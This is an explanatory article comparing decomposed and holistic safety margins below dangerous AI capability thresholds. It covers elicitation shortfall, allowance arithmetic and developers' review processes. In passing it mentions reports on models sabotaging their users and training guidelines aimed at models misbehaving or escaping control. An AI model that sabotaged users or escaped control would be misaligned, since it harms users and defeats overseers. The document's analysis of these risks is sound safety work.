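# Safety Margins for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Separate Allowances or One Overall Judgement

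## What is a safety margin on an AI capability threshold, and what is the dispute about?

A safety margin on an AI capability threshold is the gap a developer leaves between the test result at which it acts and the level of ability it considers dangerous. Some company policies call this gap a buffer. Developers of the most advanced AI models (frontier models) test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. The tests can be wrong, and a model's abilities can rise after testing, so a developer that waited for a test to show a dangerous ability might act too late.

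A developer can set a safety margin in two broad ways. It can list what might go wrong, give each item its own allowance and combine the allowances into a decomposed margin. Or it can weigh all the evidence together and choose one distance to cover everything, called a holistic margin. The dispute is about which method gives a better margin and which one outsiders have more reason to trust.

### Thresholds and evaluations

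A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies that existed in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Public rules also use capability thresholds. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for instance, are asked to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

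If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold back. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, this "if-then" structure helps companies avoid paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late. Crossing the threshold starts a closer examination of whether the developer's safeguards make the model acceptable to release or to train further, but it does not by itself prove that harm will follow.

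Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something that enables severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. Testers may compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. They may test for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or they may have participants simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it.

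The threshold describes an ability in the real world, but the evaluation produces a score, so somebody has to decide which score corresponds to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the hardest parts of the work. One common reference point is the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model still does much worse than a virologist with a doctorate, testers take that as a sign that the bottleneck remains. Where there is little direct evidence, domain experts may choose the score and add a safety margin for uncertainty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that they set the threshold while designing the test, to avoid arguments about it after the results are in. It also advises testing at the critical level and within a certain margin of it.

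Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. A developer with a safety margin of 15 percentage points applies safeguards when a model scores 45%, rather than waiting until it scores 60%. A model that scores 50% then triggers the safeguards, even though its score is below the threshold.

### Why a score just below the threshold may not be safe

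A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may still be capable of it, because the failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool or bad luck. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists among the basic limits of evaluations that they cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities and cannot reliably forecast what future models will do.

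This matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. When a model is far away, even a large error would not bring it close, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that modest gains in test scores may then need no deeper study. Near the threshold, a small gain in score could be a meaningful step towards a dangerous ability. A model can cross the threshold without the developer noticing because of four sources of error or change.

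Measurement error is the difference between a model's score and the ability the testers want to measure. It can come from chance, since a model's answers vary and any set of tasks is only a sample, or from a test that measures the wrong skill. For example, METR (2024) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks and measured a success rate of 30%, plus or minus 6 percentage points.

Elicitation shortfall is the gap between what testers got a model to do and what it could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). In the same experiments, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on only 5% of the tasks, against 30% for the version OpenAI had trained further. Testing only the raw version would have missed most of what the model could do. METR had spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw version, so the true gap may be smaller. Its researchers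 then tried to raise the fine-tuned version's score with better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to add much to a competently fine-tuned model, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

Post-release enhancement is a gain in a model's capability after testing, made by adding tools, prompting methods, fine-tuning or computing power to the same model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models once researchers applied a new method for using more computation on each answer. This is also a reason for caution about METR's 2024 result. According to Goemans and colleagues, extra computation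 at the time of use did little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, has since made models respond to it much better.

Capability growth is the rise in ability, from further training or in successor models, before the next full assessment. A developer might test a model in March and keep training it, so that it crosses the threshold by June, before the next full test in September. Some developers are looking for ways to test an intermediate version and then use automated checks to confirm that later changes stay within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative estimates of how much a model may change.

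The boundaries between these sources are partly a matter of convention. If testers fail to think of a prompting method that already exists, the missing performance is elicitation shortfall, but if somebody invents the method a month after the test, the same gain is post-release enhancement. Other authors draw the boundaries differently. METR, which suggested adding a safety margin for later improvements in March 2024, distinguished improvements the developer makes before its next round of evaluation from those made by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the model. Goemans and colleagues sort gains by what somebody adds to the model: computation, software built around it, or restricted assets such as classified data. Two careful developers could therefore divide the same margin differently.

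### Dividing a margin and putting numbers on it

A developer chooses whether to divide the margin among named sources and, separately, whether to state it as a number. Discussions of margins easily confuse these choices. Anthropic's early policy used a number without dividing the margin, keeping a single sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). A developer could also divide the margin without using numbers, by listing its reasons for caution and giving no amount for any of them.

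The table shows the range of possibilities for the invented threshold of 60%. For simplicity, it adds the allowances together, which is only one way of combining them.

| Type of margin | What the developer might state |
|---|---|
| Unexplained judgement | "We act well before a model reaches the threshold." |
| One undivided number | "We act at 45%." |
| Named sources without sizes | "We act early because tests are noisy, testers miss abilities and models improve." |
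| Named and sized allowances | "We act at 45%: 4 points for measurement error, 5 for elicitation shortfall, 3 for post-release enhancement and 3 for capability growth." |
| Sized allowances plus a reserve | "We act at 40%: the same four allowances, and 5 points for anything we have not listed." |

A reserve is a part of the margin that the developer does not assign to any named source. The developer has to set its size by overall judgement, even when the rest of the margin is divided into separate allowances, because no data exist on the size of a problem that nobody has identified.

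Much of the caution in current practice has no stated size. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, has threshold scores "set conservatively to err on the side of safety" but gives no amount. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) treats sufficiently conservative thresholds as one remedy if testers have not drawn out a model's full abilities. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) This kind of caution is an implicit margin. It is part of the test's assumptions or design, and a reader cannot tell how large it is. A developer can also express caution in time. Besides leaving "buffer room" for better techniques, the Frontier Model Forum mentions treating test results as valid for a limited period, after which the developer tests again.

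Some proposals partly combine the two approaches. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for a margin, including uncertain risk estimates and the limits of elicitation, but they don't specify how much margin each reason requires. They do offer one overall figure. If a company would set a threshold at human expert level, they suggest setting it about halfway to that level instead, particularly for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) the developer intends to publish, since published weights can't be taken back.

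The same report has a rule that in effect sets an allowance for a single source of uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 points, meaning that access to the model raises novices' success rate by 20 points, and a study estimates the uplift at 14 points with a confidence interval from 6 to 22. A developer that compares the 14-point estimate with the threshold will conclude that the model is below it, but one that uses the upper end of the interval will not. Raman and colleagues present both as options and add that an interval overlapping the threshold should prompt a larger study. Using the upper end amounts to an allowance of 8 points for statistical error, calculated from data, but it doesn't cover elicitation shortfall or changes after the test.

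Attempts to estimate the other sources are at an earlier stage. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to predict how much tools, software scaffolding and fine-tuning will add to models over time, partly to inform risk assessments. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a tool raises a model's performance to that of one trained with five times the compute, the gain is five. The forecasters warn that their work contains a lot of guesswork, some of it not well justified.

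### The claims for and against splitting

One of three arguments for a decomposed margin is that it is more transparent, because named allowances show which errors the developer considered and how seriously it took each one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar argument about evaluations in general. It proposes that regulation require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that testers drew out the model's abilities adequately. The paper does not discuss margins, and asking developers to set a separate allowance for each possible error goes a step further than its proposal.

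Separate allowances are said to be auditable because an outsider can check each one against evidence. If a developer allows 5 points for elicitation shortfall and independent testers later get 12 points more out of the same model, the allowance was too small. A single overall judgement has no such item to check. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors, have a justification and account for uncertainties, but they reached no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold. The questions were about thresholds, and the answers don't settle whether a margin should be split into separate allowances.

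Supporters of splitting the margin can also argue that it makes developers easier to compare. Two companies may both act 15 points early, one because its test is noisy and the other because it expects capability to grow rapidly. A regulator who sees only the total margin cannot tell these cases apart.

The argument against separate allowances is that they give false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert consultation rather than historical data. An allowance of "3 points for post-release enhancement" might look like a measurement when it is a guess.

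Critics could also argue that separate allowances are easier to negotiate down. A manager with a release date can question each one individually, and several small cuts, each defensible on its own, could shrink the margin by more than anyone would have approved in a single decision. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds, but the survey did not address whether splitting a margin makes this easier.

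The remaining objection is that a developer that has filled in four allowances may feel it has covered everything and forget the sources that are not on the list. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict all the ways people will use their models, and they single out gains from restricted assets as very hard to estimate. The threshold itself could also be in the wrong place, which none of the four allowances covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds, for instance, that OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

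Few authors have argued directly for or against splitting a safety margin on an AI capability threshold. Most authors in the AI literature only recommend caution, list reasons for it, or ask for clearer assumptions. Much of the evidence on the six claims therefore comes from research on human judgement and from fields that have used safety margins for decades. This evidence does not automatically apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates of components, which AI developers do not have. Aviation safety deals mainly with unintentional failures, whereas AI thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, more often concern deliberate misuse.

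## How is a margin built from separate allowances?

To build a decomposed margin, a developer fixes the threshold and a scale, lists the sources of error and change, sets an allowance for each, and chooses a rule for combining them. It then subtracts the combined allowance from the threshold to get the alert level, the score at which it acts, and records the evidence with an expiry date. Engineers and measurement scientists have long drawn up similar tables, known as error budgets, and the arithmetic below comes from their practice, not from AI research.

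### The threshold, the scale and the list

The threshold comes first because every allowance must be in the same unit as the threshold. Test points are the simplest choice, but a one-point rise doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. A rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain than a one-point rise in the middle of the range. An allowance of 5 points measured on models that score 40% may therefore be wrong for a model approaching a threshold of 80%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues rescaled scores from a public leaderboard for this reason when they studied the software around AI agents.

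Effective compute, unlike a test score, has no ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 enhancement methods that improved models about as much as five times more pre-training would, generally using less than 1% of the pre-training compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives a range of five to twenty times in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas because the benefit depends on the task. A developer that uses effective compute must also work out how much compute separates its model from the dangerous ability, which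 can be harder than reading a test score.

The scale includes the conditions of the test. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI explains that without the limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizons, which are the lengths of task they can complete, measured by how long a human would take. It also accepts that results under the limit understate what the models can do. A developer can keep a restricted test for comparison, but its allowance for elicitation shortfall should then include the performance lost to the restriction.

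The list of sources usually starts with measurement error, elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth, and a developer may add a reserve. Because the boundaries between these sources are partly a matter of convention, the developer must count each possible gain under only one of them. For example, if testers allow a model 1 million tokens per task and a user later pays for 10 million, a developer that counts the gain as both elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement will allow for it twice.

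The developer must also decide whose efforts the allowances cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests enhancing a model about as much as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. AISI's protocol distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources. An allowance sized for a lone amateur would be too small for a well-funded group.

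### What data could size each allowance

Each allowance has an expected part and a spread part. The expected part is the average amount by which a model's real ability exceeds its test score because of a given source. The spread part covers the chance that this gap is larger than average. If testers typically miss 3 points of ability but could plausibly miss 6, both parts are 3 points.

The data for a measurement-error allowance can come from the test itself. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, planned three attempts at each of 139 general-assistant tasks for every combination of five models and three harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its work. Starace estimated the uncertainty in each score with a bootstrap, which redrew the tasks at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score each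 time. The middle 95% of the results formed a confidence interval. Starace kept all attempts at a task together when redrawing, because treating them as unrelated would have made the interval too narrow.

Chance errors average out to zero, so this allowance has an expected part of 0 and is all spread. Its size depends largely on the number of tasks. If a model scores 62% on independent pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 260 tasks and 14 with 12. AISI says the samples in one of its cyber experiments were large enough to show the benefit of more computation but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

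A bootstrap does not reveal a fault in the test, so a developer needs other evidence, such as repeat tests with different software, to estimate the size of errors that affect a whole set of results. Starace found a 14-point gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks when crashed runs counted as failures. The gap doubled to 28 points when Starace left out runs affected by a known software defect.

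A developer can estimate elicitation shortfall by repeating the test with more effort and seeing how far the score rises. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They raised the token limits, had the models summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed repeated answers. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain from replacing the usual token limit with the larger one.

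| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
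| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

A developer could use an average gain as the expected part of the margin, which would be about 12 points on the mathematics benchmark and close to zero on the software benchmarks. The software tests already had generous limits, so little was left to gain. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved even though the usual limit was tiny. Before using a plus-or-minus figure for the spread part, the developer would have to check that it describes variation between models and not uncertainty about the average, since these can differ greatly.

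These gains could be too low for a safety margin, because McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods to establish a lower bound and found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. The gains could also be too high for some threats. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right but 8.3 when they did not, and a person attempting a dangerous biological procedure may have no such feedback. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems. A developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own dangerous-capability evaluation to get an allowance it could defend.

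Giving a model more tokens is only one form of elicitation. Starace's results suggest that testers who try a single harness could miss much more, although one of the three harnesses also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference between their results. The results did not support Starace's prediction that harness choice would matter less for more capable models.

For post-release enhancement, the developer needs to know how much other people could improve the same model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models improve their own harnesses while their weights stayed fixed. Each model examined its failed attempts, proposed small changes to its instructions or controls, and kept a change only if it raised the score on one set of tasks without lowering it on another. Scores rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by between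 3.5 and 40.6 points. The average gain was 17 points, with a standard deviation of 12.

A developer could use these figures for the expected part and as the basis for the spread part, but they would probably be too large for a model it had tested with a good harness. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a minimal harness, so some of the gain is what other testers would call elicitation shortfall. By contrast, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, started with a working product. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, with the same model on 50 software tasks. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, but the success rate did not rise significantly. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, and the product's developers were not trying to extract a dangerous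 ability.

People who deliberately try to improve a model's performance may get more out of it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours of graphics-processor time, costing less than $36, to improve a hacking agent built on an open model. Its success rate on a set of 36 security puzzles rose by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%. This result depended on repeated attempts, so an attacker whose target locks the account after a few failures could not use the same methods. The developer should therefore size the allowance for the kind of attack it has in mind.

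A developer can also make some of the enhancements itself before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, but it still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a model below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. The allowance then has to cover only what outsiders could add beyond the developer's own attempt. Its size over time is still hard to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues say their data do not show how harnesses have improved over the years or how much further they could improve.

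For capability growth, a developer can multiply a recent rate of progress by the time until the next full test. AISI compared models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024 by AISI's dating, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 0.45 steps a month. If the trend were steady and the next test were six months away, the expected part of the allowance would be 2.7 steps. The spread part would come from how far individual models fall from the trend.

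Other measures grow exponentially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with the 2.5-million-token limit, time horizons on its cyber tasks have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 in six months. The rate must be up to date, because an older one can underestimate current growth.

### Combining the allowances

The developer adds the expected parts. If testers miss 3 points on average and later tools add 4 on average, the combined average is 7, whether or not the errors are related. The spread parts can't always be added this way, because testers might miss more than usual in a case where later tools add less than usual. The chance of every source being at its worst at once may therefore be small, depending on whether the errors tend to be large in the same cases.

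In the formulas below, M is the margin, e is the expected part of each allowance, s is its spread part, and Σ means the sum over all the sources. Simple addition assumes that all the errors reach their high values together:

M = Σe + Σs

Root-sum-square assumes that the errors are unrelated. The developer squares each spread part, adds the squares and takes the square root:

M = Σe + √(Σs²)

A common correlation covers the cases in between. Correlation is a number that describes how far two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. (It can also be negative, if one tends to fall when the other rises.) With the same correlation ρ between every pair of sources, the formula is:

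M = Σe + √((1 − ρ)Σs² + ρ(Σs)²)

Setting ρ to 0 gives root-sum-square, and setting it to 1 gives simple addition. The spread parts must all represent the same level of caution, such as the same multiple of the standard deviation.

Here is an invented example, with a threshold of 80 points on a test scored out of 100.

| Source | Expected part | Spread part |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 | 3 |
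| Elicitation shortfall | 3 | 3 |
| Post-release enhancement | 4 | 4 |
| Capability growth | 3 | 2 |

The expected parts add up to 10 and the spread parts add up to 12, so simple addition gives a margin of 22. If the errors are independent, the spread parts are combined by adding their squares (9, 9, 16 and 4) and taking the square root of the total. The square root of 38 is about 6.2, so the margin is about 16.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the total under the square root is half of 38 plus half of 144 (the square of 12), or 91. Its square root is about 9.5, so the margin is about 19.5.

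| Combining rule | Combined spread | Margin | Alert level | Result for a model scoring 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 12 | 22 | 58 | Developer acts |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 60.5 | Developer acts |
| Independence | 6.2 | 16.2 | 63.8 | Model passes |

A model that scores 62 passes only if the developer treats the errors as independent or weakly correlated, with a correlation of at most about 0.25. The allowances are the same in all these cases. The combining rule alone moves the alert level by 5.8 points, which is more than the expected part or the spread part of any single source.

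The choice also changes how much protection the developer gets. Suppose each spread part is large enough to cover its own source 95% of the time, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors are independent, root-sum-square keeps the overall protection at 95%, while simple addition raises it to about 99.9%. With root-sum-square, the protection falls to about 86% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 80% if they are perfectly correlated.

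Developers can also make the mistake of applying root-sum-square to whole allowances. In the example, these are 3, 6, 8 and 5 points, which gives a margin of 11.6. The expected parts alone require 10, so only 1.6 points would remain for the spread. Squaring the expected parts along with the spread wrongly treats average gains as chance errors that might cancel out.

There is some evidence that the errors in an AI margin's separate allowances are correlated. AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when it increased the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer that tested only at the lower limit would underestimate both the elicitation shortfall and capability growth, for the same reason.

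Errors can also offset each other. If testers overlook a good harness that already exists, the elicitation shortfall is large, but there may be less left for people to invent after release. A negative correlation between these two sources would reduce the combined spread. None of the studies above estimates the correlation between all four sources, so choosing any figure, whether 0, 0.5 or 1, would be a judgement. A reader who checks every allowance in a table may not notice that the alert level also depends on this judgement, which is made outside the table.

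### Setting the alert level and keeping it current

Once the developer has chosen a rule, it subtracts the margin from the threshold and compares the result with the model's measured score. It should use the plain score. If it has already taken the upper end of a confidence interval, as Raman and colleagues suggest as one option, an allowance for the same statistical error would count that error twice. The test conditions must also match those assumed when the allowances were set. A developer that switches to a stronger harness should see the score rise and can then reduce the allowance for elicitation shortfall, but only after running the new test.

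The written record should include the source of each figure, the models and harnesses behind it, the token limit, the date and the level of caution. It should also state the combining rule and the reason for choosing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for saying that it takes uncertainty about later enhancements into account without stating the size of the buffer. The record should also include failed experiments. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, partly to prevent duplicated work. A series of serious but unsuccessful attempts to raise a score is also evidence that the elicitation allowance can be small.

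Each allowance needs its own expiry date because the evidence behind each one goes out of date at a different rate. An estimate of statistical error remains valid as long as the test and the model stay the same. An allowance for post-release enhancement can become too small when somebody publishes a better harness or when computing gets cheaper. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford large token budgets, so abilities that were once too expensive to use may become accessible.

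The allowance for capability growth has the clearest time limit. If the 3 expected points in the example cover three months of growth and the next full test slips to six months, the expected part rises to 6 points at the same rate of growth. With a correlation of 0.5, the alert level falls from 60.5 to 57.5, even if the spread part stays at 2. A model that scored 59 would have passed under the original schedule, but the developer would now have to act.

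## How is a margin set by overall judgement?

To set a holistic margin, a developer gathers all its evidence about a model and writes an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold. Other people look for faults in the argument, a named person or body decides whether to accept it, and the developer records the reasons. The result can be a single number, such as an alert level of 60 on a test where the threshold is 80. It can also be a decision about whether one model is far enough below the threshold to go without stronger safeguards until the next assessment.

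This method suits thresholds that no single test score can represent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by about 81. A developer can look for signs that a model has crossed the threshold in test results and in the pace of its own research, but it has no 100-point scale from which to subtract a margin.

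### From an opinion to a safety case

Suppose a model scores 62 on a test where the threshold is 80. An expert who says only "this model is not close" has given an opinion. A safety case for the same conclusion would first say what it covers, such as release through the company's own service for the next three months. It would then make claims and attach evidence to each one:

- The test measures the right skill, because two virologists who did not write the tasks reviewed them.
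- Testers drew out most of the model's ability, because another month of work with three harnesses added only 2 points.
- Better tools would help little, because the model nearly always fails at the same step, where it misreads laboratory results, and extra software did not fix this.
- The model will not improve through training, because the developer will not train it further before the next test.

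A critic can attack any of these claims, but could only disagree with the bare opinion. If somebody builds a harness that stops the model from misreading the results, for example, the third claim fails and the developer has to reconsider its conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents such arguments as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

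The claims resemble the rows in a table of allowances, but they have no numerical values. For example, the safety case contains no 4-point allowance for better tools. The people who decide must judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the model is far enough from the dangerous capability.

Experts who set a margin by overall judgement can use evidence that is hard to convert into points. An expert who sees the model fail repeatedly at one step learns something about elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth at once. To enter that evidence in a table of separate allowances, the developer would have to divide it among three allowances and estimate how strongly their errors are correlated.

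### How developers reach the decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, which covers the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, what they decided. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

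In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

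The policy requires an external review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much that public readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and recommended that it request one next time.

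METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. The review is the second of two versions, and METR (2026) expected it to cover the changes that Anthropic would make to the public report. A reviewer can find the case for "very low" too weak without believing that the risk is high, but the finding is still serious for a safety margin because the developer has to show that the model is far enough from the threshold.

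METR has reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own against the people using it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Verbal conclusions like "very low" avoid false precision, but a reader could take the phrase to mean one in a thousand or one in a million, which makes it hard to say later whether the judgement was wrong.

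Google DeepMind uses the phrase "holistic assessments" for its whole risk assessment process, of which the margin is only one part. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), these assessments include a systematic search for risks, comprehensive analyses of a model's capabilities and explicit decisions about whether the risk is acceptable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the margin a "safety buffer" but does not give its size. Google uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move an alert threshold. Google may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk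 is acceptable. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but an outsider who does not know the size of the buffer cannot tell whether Google has corrected a mistake or lowered its standard.

For its AI research threshold, Google gives an argument where a decomposed margin would have an allowance. It says its tests must generally be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does. It does not expect this for AI research, where it already tries as hard as anyone, so it may also use evidence of how much AI speeds up its own work. In effect, Google has judged that the elicitation shortfall is small for this threshold, without putting a number on it. More generally, it admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

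At OpenAI, who has the final say depends on the decision. For capability thresholds, the *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that make it easier to stop training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

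*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI intends the process to work. Once a team has written its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run.

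Giving each reviewer a veto makes the decision more cautious. If three reviewers each had an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, at least one would notice it about 88% of the time. Individual vetoes would also stop more safe runs. The guidelines mainly concern a model misbehaving or escaping control during training, but a developer could use the same procedure to judge how far a model is from a capability threshold.

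### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Instead of choosing a size for the margin, a developer can then follow a precautionary rule and act as if the model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. This reverses the burden of proof, because with a sized margin the developer acts only when the score reaches the alert level.

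Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the model's knowledge of the subject meant that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger safeguards its policy required for models past that threshold. These include software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so it still had to judge how far the model was from a higher threshold.

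OpenAI also used a similar rule for its "High" level of cyber capability. Its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company would therefore plan as though each new model could reach that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the rule to the higher "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day. Because its framework requires safeguards during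 development at that level, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

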